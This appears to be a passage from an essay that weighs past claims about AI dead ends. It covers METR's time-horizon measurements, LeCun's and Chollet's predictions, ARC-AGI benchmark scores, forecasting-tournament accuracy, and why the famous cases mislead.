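Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task and has a constant failure rate on each, with a half-life of 10 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. It completes 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate across all tasks would predict 4 per cent for 10-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25 per cent of them, almost all easy ones. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall during a task, although it is constant in every one. Ord mentioned this possibility in a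 footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kind of curve METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. It can't rule out a constant rate in every task either, unless it drops steeply with task length.

Repeated runs provide more information. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 56 per cent of the time, exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that this match holds for any mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. The matching single task is more than twice as long if failure rates fall during a task, and less than twice as long if they rise.

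In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in an older release, including o3 and GPT-5, the rate appeared to rise at some point during the task. That result disappeared in the newer release when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, which can't be confirmed from the data. A task's difficulty might grow faster than the time a person needs for it.

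Ord no longer supports a constant rate, but the evidence does not clearly favour the alternative. The choice between them matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fitting METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

### METR's time horizons and their limits

METR calls T the 50 per cent time horizon. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for ten hours. In its first paper, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable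 because it had too few tasks of that length.

The trend is more certain than the individual values. Changing the tasks in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

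In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

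Growing horizons are strong evidence against LeCun's prediction, but not evidence of high reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizons for 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those for 50 per cent. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

LeCun still does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He now also relies on a different premise, though. In a debate that The Decoder describes, he granted that the models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form, but argued that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. His alternative, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at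 NYU seminar*, is JEPA, an architecture that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. Experiments on sums and software don't test his argument about physical reality. Testing it will require evidence from tasks in the physical world, including whether JEPA does better on them than language models.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made a narrower claim that is easier to test. He thinks pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives a model memorised skills, but that more of it won't give the model the ability to solve kinds of problem that are new to it. In 2019 he introduced a test of that ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new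 grid.

If Chollet was right, larger pre-trained models would continue to do badly, and for years they did. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet noted that scores rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Even GPT-4.5, a much larger model from 2025, reached only about 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, while people consistently score above 95.

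Reasoning models were then released. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has also introduced two harder versions. The third version of the test consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 98% |
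| ARC-AGI-2 | Best entry in the 2025 competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

(The figures for 2026 come from ARC Prize's own reports, including *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.)

These scores don't refute the claim about pre-training alone, because developers trained o3 and its successors further by rewarding correct answers, and the models write long chains of reasoning about each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. Chollet counts such systems as examples of the shift he had called for to "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it. Similarly, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the defining theme of that year's competition as the refinement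 loop, in which a program repeatedly improves its solution to one puzzle. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

But Chollet's broader claim fared badly. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, he was sceptical in 2024 that language-model approaches would solve ARC, and thought existing methods had reached a plateau. Within months, o3, a language model with extra training, had solved most of it. Chollet had said the question was empirical, and he called o3's result surprising and said all intuitions about AI would have to change.

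The narrow claim could become impossible to disprove, because all the leading models now have extensive training after pre-training, and any success can be credited to the added methods. A fair test would compare models of several sizes with and without those methods. GPT-4.5 is the closest published example, and it supports Chollet. Pre-training may still have been a good investment, since the added methods build on what the model learned from text. Chollet's premise about what pre-training lacks has held up well so far, but his premise that supplying the rest would require leaving language models behind has not.

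### Forecasts that were too high or too low

Neural networks attracted extravagant hopes before Minsky and Papert criticised them. In 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years after that overoptimistic forecast, people drew far too pessimistic a conclusion from a theorem about the same machine.

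Recent forecasts of test scores have done better than either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right for two, fairly close for another two, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Judging by the reasons they gave, some forecasters relied on how hard Cybench looked instead of extending the existing trend.

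The errors that the Forecasting Research Institute has found have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions answered by mid-2025, which covered AI and other risks such as pandemics, so knowing the subject gave the experts no clear advantage. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

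The same panel's longer forecasts will take decades to check. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year of artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. To qualify, a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model can pass a test long before it can do the job, so someone who underestimated progress on a benchmark could still be right about when general intelligence will arrive.

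Forecasts based on time horizons may err the other way. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real internal tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than implied by METR's trend or by the original scenario in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress. This result covers only four months at one company. Messy office work also differs from the tasks METR measured, so the comparison is better evidence against applying METR's trend to all work than against the trend itself.

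### Why the famous cases mislead

Most of the sceptical arguments above look wrong, at least in their broad forms. This doesn't show that dead-end claims are usually wrong, because what happened afterwards affects which ones people remember.

Claims that an approach is a dead end are more likely to become famous when they turn out to be wrong, so the famous cases make such claims look less reliable than they are. Suppose experts make 100 of these claims and 80 are correct. If two of the correct claims and ten of the mistaken ones become famous, then ten of the 12 famous claims are wrong, even though 80% of all the claims were right. The people who doubted neural networks are well known in the field because neural networks now run products that hundreds of millions of people use, while few people can name those who correctly dismissed a method that nobody uses any more.

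Calling an approach a dead end can also affect whether it succeeds. Neural networks seemed to confirm their critics' view in the 1970s partly because so few people were working on them. Some approaches that look like dead ends today may have failed only for lack of effort, and a list of past predictions can't show how many.

People also remember optimistic forecasts selectively. If a company announces a breakthrough and then fails, its forecast may be forgotten along with it, while a bold prediction that came true becomes part of the founder's story. Many claims on both sides also have no deadline, so their supporters never have to admit they were wrong. LeCun's slide, for example, gives no date by which developers should have given up.

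Surveys such as Epoch AI's avoid much of this, because the organisers fix the questions and the closing date before anyone knows the answers, then count every forecast. So far, these surveys have mostly covered next year's test scores. To learn how often experts are right when they call an approach a dead end, someone would have to record these claims as experts make them, including claims about obscure methods, and decide in advance what would count as success.
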